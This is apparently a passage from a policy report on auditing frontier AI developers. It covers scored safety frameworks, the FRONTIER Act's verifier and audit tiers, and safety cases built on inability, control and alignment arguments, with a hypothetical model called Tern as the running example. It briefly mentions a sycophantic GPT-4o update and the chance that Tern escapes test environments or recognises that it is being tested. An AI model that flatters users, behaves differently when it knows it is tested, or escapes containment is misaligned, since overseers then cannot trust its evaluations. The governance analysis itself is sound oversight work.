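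The frameworks are fairly definite about how each company decides whether to develop or release a model, and nine of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. They are much weaker on who could challenge the decision. Only Anthropic's framework clearly established a senior officer for AI risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. No framework included a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

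Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' frameworks, so a low score does not prove weak practice. A company might do more than its framework promises, or less. The researchers also scored whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework.

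The findings still matter for audits because many of the promises are too vague to break. If a company promises only that it "may consider" pausing development, an auditor can report full compliance whatever the company does.

### Whether good procedures are enough

A company can follow sensible procedures and still release a dangerous model. OpenAI put its sycophantic GPT-4o update through its usual checks, so an auditor who confirmed only that staff had completed each step would have approved it. A developer can also test conscientiously but measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build.

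Auditors can partly meet this objection by judging whether the procedures are adequate as well as whether the company follows them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would require both judgments for the biggest companies. It would apply to any developer that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish and follow a framework and pay for an annual audit of their compliance.

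A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as its releases.

Developers would pay their own verifiers, and Sexton (2026) warns in *Check Before Launch* that badly designed rules could turn those verifiers into rubber stamps. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, expects competition to reward the best verifiers. But developers might prefer a lenient verifier, so a lot would depend on whether the government was willing to withdraw licences. Under the bill, a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified lacked acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the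 problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

A thorough review of a company does not settle whether a particular model should be released. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. He wants either CAISI or licensed verifiers to be required to make that decision. A release permit has to identify what the developer may release, because permission for whatever the company makes next would be far too broad.

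The bill still addresses particular models in two places. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for a substantial modification. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 unless renewed, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. If an order named only "Tern", the developer could argue that it did not cover next month's update.

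Reviewing both the company and the model makes sense because each review provides different evidence. Auditors can inspect the company to find out whether its records and test results deserve trust, and officials can then use those records to decide about a particular model.

Small developers are harder to cover this way. A company that trained Tern for about $200 million and did little else would fall below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. The bill's compute threshold would require it to publish a report on Tern, but it would not need a framework or an audit.

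King identifies two more gaps. The first is that a company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and still avoid the top tier. Under the bill's wording, it would also avoid the middle tier. He would let either revenue or spending qualify a company for the top tier. The second gap is that officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller training runs dangerous.

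Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good answer to companies that split up to stay below a threshold, since bank regulators already look for common control and the bill counts affiliates together. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, though they would still want special rules for the largest companies and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. Their own example of o1-mini makes this worry harder to dismiss. A spending test would cover OpenAI, but once one company has learned to train a small, capable model, much smaller companies may soon do the same.

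The bill's prospects are uncertain. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, and the Illinois legislature has passed its own bill requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January will have to start again.

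### The safety case as a review object

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The idea comes from safety-critical engineering. A regulator could review the safety case itself, examining the developer's reasoning and evidence and accepting or rejecting the argument. The European Code's Model Report is already close to a safety case because it includes a detailed justification for accepting the risks.

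Stelling and colleagues describe three arguments developers typically use. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. In a control argument, it tries to show that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the ability. In an alignment argument, it tries to show that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

Tern's developer might need all three. It could try to use Tern's 20% score on the biological tasks to argue that the model cannot take a novice through the whole process of making a weapon. Tern solves 60% of the hacking puzzles, so the developer could not make the same argument about hacking and would have to show that its classifiers and access rules stop most attacks. It could cite 3,000 runs without an escape as evidence that Tern is unlikely to escape from a test environment, though this evidence would be weaker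 if Tern had recognised that they were tests.

The developer can revise a safety case one part at a time. A new classifier would affect the control argument for hacking but not the inability argument for biology, because testers measured the model's biology skills with no classifiers running. Another round of training could affect every argument. A reviewer could use the safety case to see which evidence the developer needs to replace.

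A safety case can also be persuasive but wrong, especially since the developer writes it and chooses the evidence. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors verify most or all of the case at level 2 and check every material part directly at level 3.

The developer should also have a firm duty to keep the safety case up to date. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promised to update its safety cases through red-teaming and revised threat models. Stelling and colleagues found that in version 3.0 it said only that they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

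A safety case has to name the versions it covers, no matter how often the developer revises it, because each test result comes from one configuration. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certificate specify the model version, the safety configuration and how users access the model, and define which changes require another evaluation. Without those details, Tern's developer could keep relying on a safety case after replacing the model it described.
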